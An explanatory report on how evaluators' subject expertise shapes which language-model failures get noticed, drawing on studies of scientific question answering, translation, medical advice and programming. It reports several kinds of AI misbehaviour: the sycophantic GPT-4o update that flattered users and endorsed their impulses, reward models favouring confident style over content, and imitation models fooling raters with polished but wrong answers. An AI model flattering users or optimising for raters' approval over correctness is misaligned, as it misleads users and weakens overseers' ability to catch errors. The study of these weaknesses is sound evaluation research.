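# How evaluators' domain expertise determines which model failures become visible

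## What it takes for a model failure to be noticed

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on people to notice bad answers. Some of those people are users who wanted the answer. Others are raters, whom a developer pays or asks to judge outputs. A smaller number are domain experts, people trained in the subject of the answer, so a cardiologist judging a tax answer is a non-expert. These people notice different errors, and an error that none of them notices does not appear in the judgements that shape the next model or in complaints about the current one.

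In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) describe a case from NASA's Langley Research Center in which scientists asked a question-answering system about their own papers. One question concerned the shake-down testing of a microphone array before its deployment. The answer gave a place and a year, reported that only 8 of 185 microphones had needed replacing, and mentioned extremes of temperature and humidity. It reads like a competent summary. The scientist called it "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the primary shake-down test, and labelled the fault partly as an error of chronology. The system's developer, a specialist in language processing, labelled the same answer as lacking detail and missing crucial information, but did not mark an error in the order of events. The developer was working from the scientist's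 written comments, and would probably have noticed less without them.

Other answers in the study were simply wrong. When a scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, the system gave an explanation based on "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". All four are terms from optics, but the explanation left out diffraction, the principle on which the device works. The scientist objected, but a reader who didn't know the physics would have had little reason to.

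### Where human judgement enters

A developer first trains a model to predict text and then to answer questions in a conversational format. Human judgement usually comes in after that, when a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer by giving each one a score (a standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability of preference). The original model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

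Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF) that the chosen answer in a pair need only be better than the alternative, so both can be wrong. Lambert also explains that RLHF is now one part of a longer process that includes training on problems with automatically checkable answers, and that models supply many of the comparisons people used to make. Outsiders do not know how the leading companies balance human and model comparisons.

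People judge a model again before its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's checks at that time: sets of test questions, hands-on sessions by experienced staff, safety tests that include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and trials in which a small number of users receive the new version. After release, the deployed system logs usage records, or telemetry, including conversations, ratings, complaints, retries and abandoned sessions. Developers use some of these records for further training. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used to train GPT-4o.

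### Four steps from error to record

A visible failure is a model error that some evaluator notices and that leaves a record developers can find. For that to happen, someone must pose a task that triggers the error, someone must notice that the output is wrong, that person must report it, and the report must survive aggregation, the stage at which developers combine many judgements into one label, one score or one decision to launch. For a single use of the model, the chance of visibility is a product:

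$$P(\text{visible}) = P(\text{posed}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{posed}) \times P(\text{reported} \mid \text{noticed}) \times P(\text{survives} \mid \text{reported})$$

Each probability is conditional on everything before it, so the product does not assume that the steps are independent.

As an invented example, suppose 1% of uses by non-experts trigger a certain specialist error, 10% of those users notice it, 20% of those who notice report it, and half the reports become usable records. A million uses would then produce 10,000 errors but only about 100 usable records. If domain experts used the same model, and the only differences were that they posed the triggering task five times as often and noticed the error six times as often, a million uses would yield 3,000 records.

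Subject knowledge affects which questions evaluators ask. One of the NASA scientists asked how a safety system that engages only in a crash would be beneficial during "nominal operation". The model's answer missed that a crash cannot count as nominal operation. Hardly anyone outside the field would think to ask this question, and people who don't ask it will not see this failure, however alert they are.

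Subject knowledge matters most obviously in noticing failures. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people using language models as sources of knowledge, attributes unnoticed errors to plausible wording, readers' mental shortcuts and the effort of checking. Plausible wording is less likely to mislead domain experts, because they know what the sentence ought to contain. Checking also takes less effort for someone who knows where to look.

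Reporting depends more on the setting. Raters report failures because it is their job, but the form limits what they can record. If it only lets them choose between two answers, they can't record that both contain the same mistake. Some early projects let raters express eight grades of preference, but Lambert notes that developers still reduced these to a binary choice for training. Experts have an advantage in reporting because they can say what is wrong. If the form allows comments, "The order of the tests is off" gives a developer more to work with than a thumbs-down.

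Users often give no overt sign that a model has failed. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a much newer model to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. A monitoring system that looked for complaints, corrections and annoyance would therefore catch 12% of the failed conversations.

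That figure combines noticing and reporting, because a user who spots a mistake and leaves without comment looks the same in the log as one who believed it. Many of these users also had little opportunity to object, because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The labelling adds uncertainty in both directions, since the newer model may have marked some answers that satisfied the user as failures and may have missed specialist errors.

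Knowledge helps least at the survival step, when others decide whether to act on an evaluator's report. Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The standard evaluations looked good and users in the trial liked the new version, so the company launched it. The model turned out to be markedly sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, which made their reports easier to discount, and the favourable user data outweighed them.

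Aggregation can start as early as the choice of raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recounts how OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by their agreement with the company's researchers, with 75% as a soft cut-off. Such a screen removes careless raters, but it also counts against a candidate who notices an error that the researchers missed. Majority voting has the same effect later, when one specialist notices an error and two other raters find the answer fine.

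### The false approval rate

When evaluators have to give a verdict, the false approval rate directly measures how often they miss failures. It is the share of wrong outputs that they accept as correct. An evaluator who accepts 70 of 100 wrong answers has a false approval rate of 70%.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the false approval rate. If a model gets 95 answers in 100 right, a rater who approves everything is 95% accurate but has a false approval rate of 100%. That rater's accuracy rises as the model improves. A rater who rejects everything has a false approval rate of zero, so the rate needs to be reported with the share of correct outputs the rater rejected. Someone also has to know which outputs are wrong. This is often another expert, and any error that expert misses is left out of the count.

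### Random and shared mistakes

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to hire more of them. This helps with random mistakes, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong box, because different people make them on different items, but it doesn't help when all the raters make the same mistake for the same reason.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the arithmetic. Let *k* evaluators average their scores, let σ² be the variance of each one's individual bias, and let ρ be the correlation between the biases of any two of them. The variance of the averaged bias is

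$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

As the panel grows, the expression falls towards zero if ρ is zero, but never below ρσ² if ρ is positive. The panel is equivalent to *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent members. Twelve evaluators with similar training and a correlation of 0.9 therefore reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent ones would, while their random noise drops to 0.29 of a single member's. Their average looks steady but is almost as biased as one person's score. The 0.9 is an illustrative value, not a measurement of real raters. The formula also leaves out any bias that all evaluators share, which averaging does not reduce.

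Majority voting can make a model failure less likely to be noticed. The classical case for it is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne identifies as a possible justification for pooling raters' verdicts on matters of fact. The theorem holds that a larger jury is more reliable if the jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not. If three independent raters each approve a wrong answer 30% of the time, their majority approves it about 22% of the time. If each approves it 70% of the time, the majority approves it 78% of the time, and adding more such raters pushes that figure towards 100%. For errors that take training to see, non-experts may well approve wrong answers more than half the time.

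Replacing human evaluators with models does not by itself remove the problem. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control in data annotation, warns that language models used as judges make similar errors when they share a model family, training data or prompts. Many verdicts may then provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

### What studies mean by expertise

So far expertise has meant subject knowledge. Researchers also use the word for practice in directing and questioning AI systems, and for skill at evaluating, which means knowing what faults to look for and how to test for them. Expertise is easy to confuse with time. If researchers give experts an hour and crowdworkers two minutes, they will attribute to knowledge what the experts found only because they had longer to look.

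People often have some of what it takes to notice a model failure, but not all of it. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, found that domain experts struggled to help design evaluation criteria because they had a limited grasp of AI concepts. They didn't fully understand what a model judge was for until they saw sample scores with the judge's explanations. At NASA, Martin-Boyle and colleagues left technical system failures off the scientists' checklist because identifying them accurately takes knowledge of language models.

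The same scientists show that subject knowledge does not guarantee skill at evaluating. Only one of the ten set out to check whether the system's citations were genuine, but at least five found fabricated citation details when they used the checklist. Their subject knowledge had not changed, though the checklist had prompted them and they were looking a second time.

Experts can find more errors on a second look, even without a checklist. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to mark errors in machine translations and later review their own marks. On review, the translators added new errors equal to 30% of their original count for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German, and deleted only about a tenth of their original marks. Agreement between separate groups of translators rose after review, which suggests that many of the additions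 were real errors. The number of errors experts catch therefore depends partly on how long they look.

In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), demonstrations and extended time helped data science students write clearer prompts, but the students still found it difficult to evaluate the output.

Because these qualities act on different steps, a result about one is weak evidence about the others. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) compared users by their skill with AI, which a model rated from their conversations. The most skilled users took on more complex tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the least skilled, and a larger share of their failures was visible. These results are evidence about what people ask and whether they push back. Potts and Sudhof state that they did not measure expertise in the subject of the task. A user who is skilled with AI but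 knows little medicine can ask a chatbot for several revisions and still accept a wrong drug dose.

Finding that experts and novices use a model in similar ways does not show that they notice the same failures. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) grouped 85 people by self-rated knowledge of building energy and self-rated AI literacy, then had them use GPT-4o to look for household energy savings. Only one of 20 measures differed between the groups, and AI literacy drove that difference. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. Jung and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the model evens out differences in expertise. It may do so for this task, but the study measured how participants used the model and what they concluded, not whether they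 would catch a planted error. An energy engineer might write the same prompts as a novice but notice an impossible figure that the novice misses.

The microphone array example needs similarly careful interpretation. The scientist who noticed that the answer omitted the primary shake-down test had written about the array, and may have recognised the gap from memory of that work as much as from training in acoustics. Another acoustics specialist, unfamiliar with the array, might have approved the answer.

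## Errors that non-experts miss

Researchers can find out what non-experts miss by having them and domain experts judge the same outputs, as studies of machine translation and medical advice have done. Other studies make only half of this comparison. In some, experts find faults in text that no lay group reads, and in others, lay raters approve outputs from a model that does badly on factual tests. These studies can still show which errors take training to see, but not how often non-experts would have caught them.

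### A schema of errors in scholarly answers

In a NASA study, Martin-Boyle and colleagues set out to produce a schema, a structured list of the errors that scientists find in answers about research papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers. One scientist worked in aeroacoustics (the study of noise from moving air) and the other in non-destructive evaluation (inspecting materials without damaging them). A system built on Mixtral, an openly available language model, retrieved sentences from the papers and generated an answer to each question. The scientists commented on the answers and labelled the faults, and a developer also labelled all 68 answers. The team then merged the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories.

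Ten more scientists tested the schema. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers and thought aloud while reading the answers for the first time. Their comments again covered all seven categories, although they had not yet seen the list. They also found new kinds of hallucination (plausible content that the model made up), such as invented equations. Hallucination is one of the 20 patterns and also has its own category, with seven sub-types.

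| Category | Error patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Completely incorrect; partially incorrect; contains hallucinations; superfluous content | An answer gave 16% as the largest difference between a simulation and an experiment, but the paper's figures ran from 1% to 14% |
| Hallucination | Sub-types: invented terms, numbers, mathematics, technical content, outside knowledge, document structure, citation details | An answer referred to page 13 of a ten-page article |
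| Incomplete answer | Major omissions; lacking details; failure to connect tables and figures with the text | A list of a method's limitations left out the main one |
| Question interpretation | Misunderstanding the question; answering a different question | A question about how researchers made two datasets comparable got an answer about improving the simulation |
| Synthesis | Failure to link claims to documents; chronological confusion; disjointed response; source confusion | An answer named a theme in "all three papers" when there were four |
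| Formatting | Verbosity; notation errors; language issues; inconsistent referencing | An answer mentioned points A and B without defining them |
| System failure | Model limitations; retrieval failures; data structure issues | According to one answer, the paper did not give the microphone architecture, which was the paper's whole subject |

Incorrect and incomplete answers were the most common faults, together making up 59% of the errors on questions about method. Hallucinations made up a smaller share of errors overall.

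The study had no lay group, so the closest available comparison is between the scientists' labels and the developer's. Of 49 distinct labels in the first round, both sides used 20, the developer alone used 14 and the scientists alone used 15. The labels only the developer used mostly concerned what the system had extracted, such as information it had missed in a table. Those only the scientists used included "partially incorrect", "inconsistent with itself" and several ways in which an omission could mislead a reader. The comparison is only suggestive, because the developer was a single language-processing specialist and not a typical lay reader.

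Without prompting, all ten of the later scientists noticed an answer that misinterpreted one of their papers, and eight noticed an answer that missed a paper's main point. As in the microphone array example, they were reading about their own work.

### Wrong facts and invented sources

One of the NASA scientists asked how a simplifying assumption affects "BVI noise". BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction, which happens when a rotor blade meets the swirling air that another blade has shed. The answer expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem", then discussed the wrong mathematical terms for this kind of noise. An attentive non-expert might notice that the initials don't match, but could not tell that the explanation was also wrong.

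*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an error that non-experts could miss. The researchers trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT's outputs. One prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older algorithm for learning from rewards. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how good a situation is and makes learning more stable. The imitation model answered that REINFORCE has a separate critic for each action, when it has none. The researchers judged the answer completely inaccurate, although it opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, just as ChatGPT's did.

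About 70 crowd workers compared ChatGPT's answers to 255 prompts with those of models trained to imitate it, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better. But on tests with known answers, training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's outputs did not make the models more accurate on general knowledge, factual questions or coding, and sometimes made them less accurate. These tests used different questions, and no expert panel graded the answers the workers saw, so the study does not show how many errors the workers missed. The researchers had also removed coding prompts because they thought crowd workers could not review them reliably, so the 70% comes from prompts that should have been easier to judge.

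People with some training in a subject still miss errors. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5). They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. They then asked 12 programmers to compare some of these answers with human ones. The programmers failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of cases, and 77% of those ChatGPT answers were wrong, although the 77% figure depends on how many wrong answers the study showed them.

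About half of the errors in the full set came from misunderstanding a concept in the question. In one case, a programmer wrote that the file upload area of a web page was not working. ChatGPT's answer dealt with file paths and other aspects of uploading a file, but the problem was in the code for the upload button. The advice seemed relevant, so a reader who did not already suspect the button could easily have spent an afternoon on it.

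In a study by Kabir and colleagues, six of the 12 programmers blamed their own lack of expertise for the errors they missed. The researchers found no significant relationship between knowing the topic and overlooking a wrong answer, but with so few participants, their test could easily have missed a real relationship.

Subject knowledge gives less protection against invented sources. The NASA system made up author names, journal titles and a "table 19" in a paper with four tables. A non-expert could catch all of these by looking them up, and a scientist who doesn't look them up will usually miss them too. One of the ten scientists happened to notice a faulty reference because it got their own name wrong.

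### Omissions, order and cause

Omissions are harder to notice than wrong facts because every sentence in the answer may be true. The NASA system was also asked how engineers had measured the microphones' performance before deployment. Its answer correctly listed sensitivity, frequency response, distortion and noise floor, but left out the measurement conditions, such as the frequency and sound pressure of the calibration signal, without which the performance figures mean little. Another question was about the main limitations of a method for modelling which satellites a receiver can see in a city. The answer discussed the method's computing demands but not their cause, which is that the number of satellite combinations grows exponentially. One scientist worried that only people who had read the paper closely would know that a whole section was missing from an answer.

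An answer can also be true but not address the question. A scientist who asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics got a description of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked." A careful non-expert has a fair chance of catching this kind of error by comparing the answer with the question.

The few words that join two statements can misstate a causal link. One answer said that a satellite-positioning algorithm finds the densest group of possible positions, "which helps in selecting" the satellites closest to the group's centre. The scientist who wrote the paper agreed about the dense group but said the connection was off. A reader has to know how the algorithm works, as well as what its parts are, to notice this error.

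Mistakes about order were either rare in the study or hard to see. None of the ten scientists raised one unprompted, and only one of them found a gap in a timeline when using the checklist.

### Unsafe medical advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied lay readers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, though with answers from GPT-3, a model now several generations old. They collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). Based on their combined ratings, 56% of the answers were high accuracy and 44% were low.

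One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a tube that drains the air. GPT-3 said the surgery might improve the condition but that this was "not guaranteed", which a lay reader could mistake for ordinary medical caution.

The researchers recruited 300 members of the public for three experiments of 100 people each. In the second experiment, participants did not know who had written each answer. They called 95% of the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' was not statistically significant. On a five-point scale, participants rated their tendency to follow the advice at 4.00 for high-accuracy answers, 3.85 for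 low-accuracy answers and 3.68 for the doctors', and these differences were not significant either.

Some of the low-accuracy answers may have been acceptable, so the 87% may overstate how often lay participants approved wrong answers. An answer that got one "yes" and three "maybes" from the reference physicians fell into the low group. These physicians also knew that they were rating AI answers, which seems to have lowered their ratings. Six other physicians rated GPT-3's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four, who did know, rated GPT-3's answers lower.

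The experiment shows that a distinction that mattered to physicians made little difference to the public. Shekar and colleagues predict that this will hold for newer models, because those models also produce false information. But stronger models make fewer errors, and the remaining ones could be easier or harder for lay readers to notice.

### Flawed research methods

The evidence on flawed methods is more recent and concerns much stronger models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access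 to graphics processors. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission. They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments, fixed technical faults on their own and supplied a script that reproduced the results. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. Someone who checked only whether the code ran and the numbers matched the paper would probably have found little wrong.

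The reviewing authors objected to how the agent reasoned from its experiments to its conclusions. In the personas paper, the agent had apparently hand-picked the main traits it studied, justified its small training set poorly and used a measure that might be circular. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the reviewing author, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Nguyen also recognised that much of the paper repeated earlier work, which a reader who did not know that work would miss.

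These reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsher than usual. No lay readers took part, but AI reviewing tools had raised many of the same criticisms while the agents were still working, including the one about hand-picked traits. The experts' main advantage in this case was knowing which flaws were fatal. The tools listed the serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, adding caveats where they should have started again.

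A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, reproduced nearly all of the failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and they don't show how often agents make such mistakes on more routine research.

### How translators and crowd workers rank the same systems

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a 2017 study in which Castilho and colleagues compared how professionals and crowd workers evaluated machine translations across 11 languages. The crowd workers rated the translations higher than the professionals did, both for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the meaning survives. They also corrected very little when they had the chance to edit. Castilho and colleagues suggested that people without translation training don't notice the subtle differences that make one version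 more suitable than another.

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that machines had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) repeated the evaluation with professional translators and with bilingual speakers without translation qualifications. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) cite retests from this period in which professionals could tell human translations from machine ones but crowd workers could not.

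Freitag and colleagues then ran a larger comparison on translations from a 2020 competition. Crowd workers and professional translators used the same scale, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), to score ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations, two of them by humans. The table shows five of the ten sets, with ranks in brackets.

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
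| Human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) |

The professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation. The crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh, but their order means little because they hardly distinguished between the translations, with eight of their ten scores within 0.12 of each other. Each segment got three professional ratings and only one crowd rating, but the extra noise from fewer ratings would tend to spread the average scores out, so it is unlikely to explain why they are so close.

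The crowd workers did better on English-to-German translations, where they ranked the two standard human translations first and second, as the professionals did. But their ten scores spanned only 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals.

A separate group of professionals marked individual errors, and their marks help explain the pattern. They gave most major errors five penalty points and most minor ones a single point. For Chinese to English, the machine translations had 1.5 times as many penalty points for accuracy as the human ones, but only 1.1 times as many for fluency. A rater who judged by how the English read would therefore have seen little difference between them, even though the machine translations got the meaning wrong more often.

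Freitag and colleagues also found that the competition's official rankings differed from the professionals', but this is weaker evidence about expertise. The official raters for English to German were a mix of researchers and translators. Those for Chinese to English were crowd workers, who compared each output with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original.

### Cues that stand in for content

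Non-experts who can't judge an answer's content have to rely on something else, such as its style. Gudibande and colleagues came close to testing the effect of style by training imitation models on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. This training taught the models to follow instructions and write confident, well-structured answers. Crowd workers rated the models highly, although the models' factual accuracy stayed flat or fell. Training on more of ChatGPT's output soon stopped raising the ratings. A larger underlying model raised both ratings and accuracy, so the raters were not responding to style alone. The researchers suggest that raters who lack expertise or have little time may miss factual errors.

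Freitag and colleagues tested how evaluators judged a German translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could while trying to preserve its meaning. Professionals ranked the reworded version third, ahead of every machine translation, while crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source word by word. The professionals also scored the reworded version below the two standard human translations, so the rewording may have made the translation somewhat worse.

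Length cannot explain why the public liked GPT-3's answers in the medical study. They averaged 40 to 44 words, not significantly different from the doctors' average of 47. Their scores on a standard readability formula did not differ significantly either. Yet participants said GPT-3's answers were easier to understand, rating them about 4.5 out of 5 against 4.0 for the doctors'. Some of the doctors' replies contained typos and clipped sentences, which a readability formula does not measure. Participants may therefore have taken ease of understanding as a sign of quality, although the experiment did not vary it.

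In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to be told at the start that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. These labels had little effect on most ratings. The "doctor" label increased trust in high-accuracy GPT-3 answers but had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy ones, which counts against the simple idea that a respectable label makes people accept bad advice.

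In interviews by Kabir and colleagues, seven of the 12 programmers said that comprehensive, easy-to-read answers with logical-sounding explanations had led them to believe wrong information. The researchers also compared 2,000 pairs of ChatGPT and human answers. ChatGPT's answers contained more language associated with confidence, such as "this will certainly fix it", while the human answers contained more warnings about side effects. People can be wrong about why they made a mistake, so the interviews identify plausible cues but don't measure how strong each one is.

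Reward models have similar weaknesses. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a survey of research on reward models, cites findings that they may favour confident-sounding or longer answers, and style over content. These biases may partly come from raters, because many reward models learn from human choices. But a reward model can also acquire its own biases in training, so it is poor evidence about what people do.

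Raters also judge a text against whatever they read alongside it. Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, reports on a study of counselling "reflections", short replies that restate what a client has said. Therapists and lay people rated reflections by GPT-2, by its more capable successor GPT-3 and by real therapists. Raters gave identical therapist reflections lower scores when they appeared among GPT-3's than among GPT-2's, and the effect was stronger for lay raters. One lay rater marked the same therapist's reflection as coherent among GPT-2's and incoherent among GPT-3's.

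### Tasks on which non-experts do about as well

Expertise makes little difference in some tasks. Reiter recalls a 2009 evaluation of weather forecasts in which lay people and experts gave broadly similar ratings. In the counselling study, lay ratings of GPT-2's reflections also followed the therapists' fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean both groups ranked the reflections identically.

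In these tasks, unlike the medical and scientific ones, lay readers have something to compare the output with. A reflection restates the client's words, so anyone who reads both can see most of the faults in the study, such as contradicting the client or wandering off topic. People also read weather forecasts often and know what they need from one. But a lay reader can judge an answer about lung surgery only by a general sense of how medical advice sounds.

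The quality of the output matters too. For GPT-3's reflections, the correlation between lay people and therapists fell to 0.44. Reiter attributes this to better models making subtler mistakes, or to their fluency misleading lay readers. The drop could also be statistical. If nearly all of GPT-3's reflections were good, the two groups would have less variation to agree about, and the correlation would fall even if lay people judged as well as before. Either way, a successful test of lay raters on an older model is weak evidence that they can judge a newer one.

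Programming falls between the two kinds of task, because a reader who doesn't know whether code is correct can sometimes run it to find out. All 12 programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study tested part of at least one answer this way. They often missed errors when checking required more effort, such as reading long documentation.

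## Errors that experts miss

Domain experts notice many errors that non-experts miss, but they don't look for everything a non-expert would. *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher et al., 2024) examined what the two groups wanted from the same answers. The researchers recruited five registered dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and lay users who had consulted a dietitian or tutor. Each participant read three requests to a chatbot, all in one subject, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers to each request, one each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini, and could add or refine criteria. GPT-4o also wrote criteria in the same two stages.

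| Topic of the request | Domain experts | Lay users | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breakfast cereal and blood sugar | Recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | Suggest high-fibre foods; compare prices | Include possible substitutes |
| Diet for Crohn's disease | Avoid high-fibre foods, lactose and processed foods | Recommend foods that won't cause flare-ups | Identify foods to increase or avoid |
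| A problem about relative speed | Explain why the solution adds the speeds | Use the time to work out the distance | Recognise that the problem is about relative speed |
| The quadratic formula | Explain why it works for any quadratic equation | Begin with a short introduction to quadratic equations | Explain how to identify the coefficients |

The lay users asked for things that the experts left out. They wanted short answers and a summary in plain language. Those judging the maths answers also wanted diagrams, which no teacher mentioned, and wanted the chatbot to tell students where they had gone wrong, which the teachers did not prioritise. Many of the lay criteria were about answers that are correct but of little use because the reader can't follow them.

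The groups differed much less in how many criteria they wrote. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians averaged 22 criteria across their three requests and the lay users 21. In maths, the teachers averaged 14 and the lay users 15. Neither maths group thought of the student's school year, which GPT-4o included.

The experts had not thought about presentation in advance, but after reading the answers they added criteria about headings, bullet points and the layout of equations. Participants in both groups sometimes struggled to turn a like or dislike into a criterion. Similarly, OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was off about GPT-4o but did not name sycophancy. The study was small, and criteria show what people intend to look for, which may differ from the errors they would catch.

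### Failures that appear only in use

Some failures happen only when a non-expert uses the system, so an expert who tests it alone may never see them. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that whoever writes a test case for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) has already done the thinking that triage requires. Real patients leave things out or start from a false belief. *MedRedFlag* (2026) presents more than 1,100 health questions from Reddit that a good answer would have to redirect, for example because they contain a mistaken assumption. A doctor inventing test questions probably wouldn't think of many of them.

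Expert-written tests can also exaggerate failure. Using cases written by clinicians, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* argues that such results depend partly on the test, which made the model answer with a single letter. On a single case, changing only the answer format could move a model's score between 0% and 100%.

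*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared models working alone with people using them on the same 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Crowd workers discussed each question with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b before choosing an answer. To test the models alone, the researchers gave each one the full text of every question 50 times. GPT-4o alone was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama alone, but its lead shrank to between 5 and 9 points when people used the models. People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. People using Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39% and better on 44%, partly because they caught some of its mistakes.

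Chang and colleagues then looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user chose a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o, working alone, had got right all 50 times. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer and the user chose another. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. These percentages are approximate because another instance of GPT-4o labelled the conversations. Most users had not copied the question closely, and many had asked a related question that left out essential information. People with a real problem may leave out more, because they must first work out which details matter, while these users had the complete question on their screens.

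Bean and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in medicine, in a study of 1,298 members of the public working with ten medical scenarios. According to the revised text of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), the three language models performed strongly on their own, but participants who used them chose an appropriate level of care no more often than a control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues attributed this to incomplete exchanges of information and difficulty using the models' suggestions. The participants were not ill themselves, and real patients might try harder or panic.

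Medical training does not necessarily close this gap. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* also describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model performed well on its own.

People can also fail to benefit from an answer when someone else asked the question. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues gave descriptions of real patients' symptoms to 600 people in Germany who were not medical professionals. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then read ready-made advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. With Ada's advice, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT's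 advice, accuracy was 54.8% before and 54.2% after, and 83% of participants kept their first choice.

Participants were sometimes right to keep their first choice. Of the 36 who had been right before ChatGPT gave them wrong advice, 22 kept their answer. Even users who followed every recommendation might have improved only modestly, since the review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reports average triage accuracy of 58% to 70% for language models and 47% to 62% for laypeople.

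ChatGPT's advice made people more cautious. The share of self-care cases that participants recognised as such fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. In separate interviews, one person had been fairly sure that the symptoms were not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. A doctor might see nothing wrong with such a list, because doctors may read it as a routine set of possibilities to rule out.

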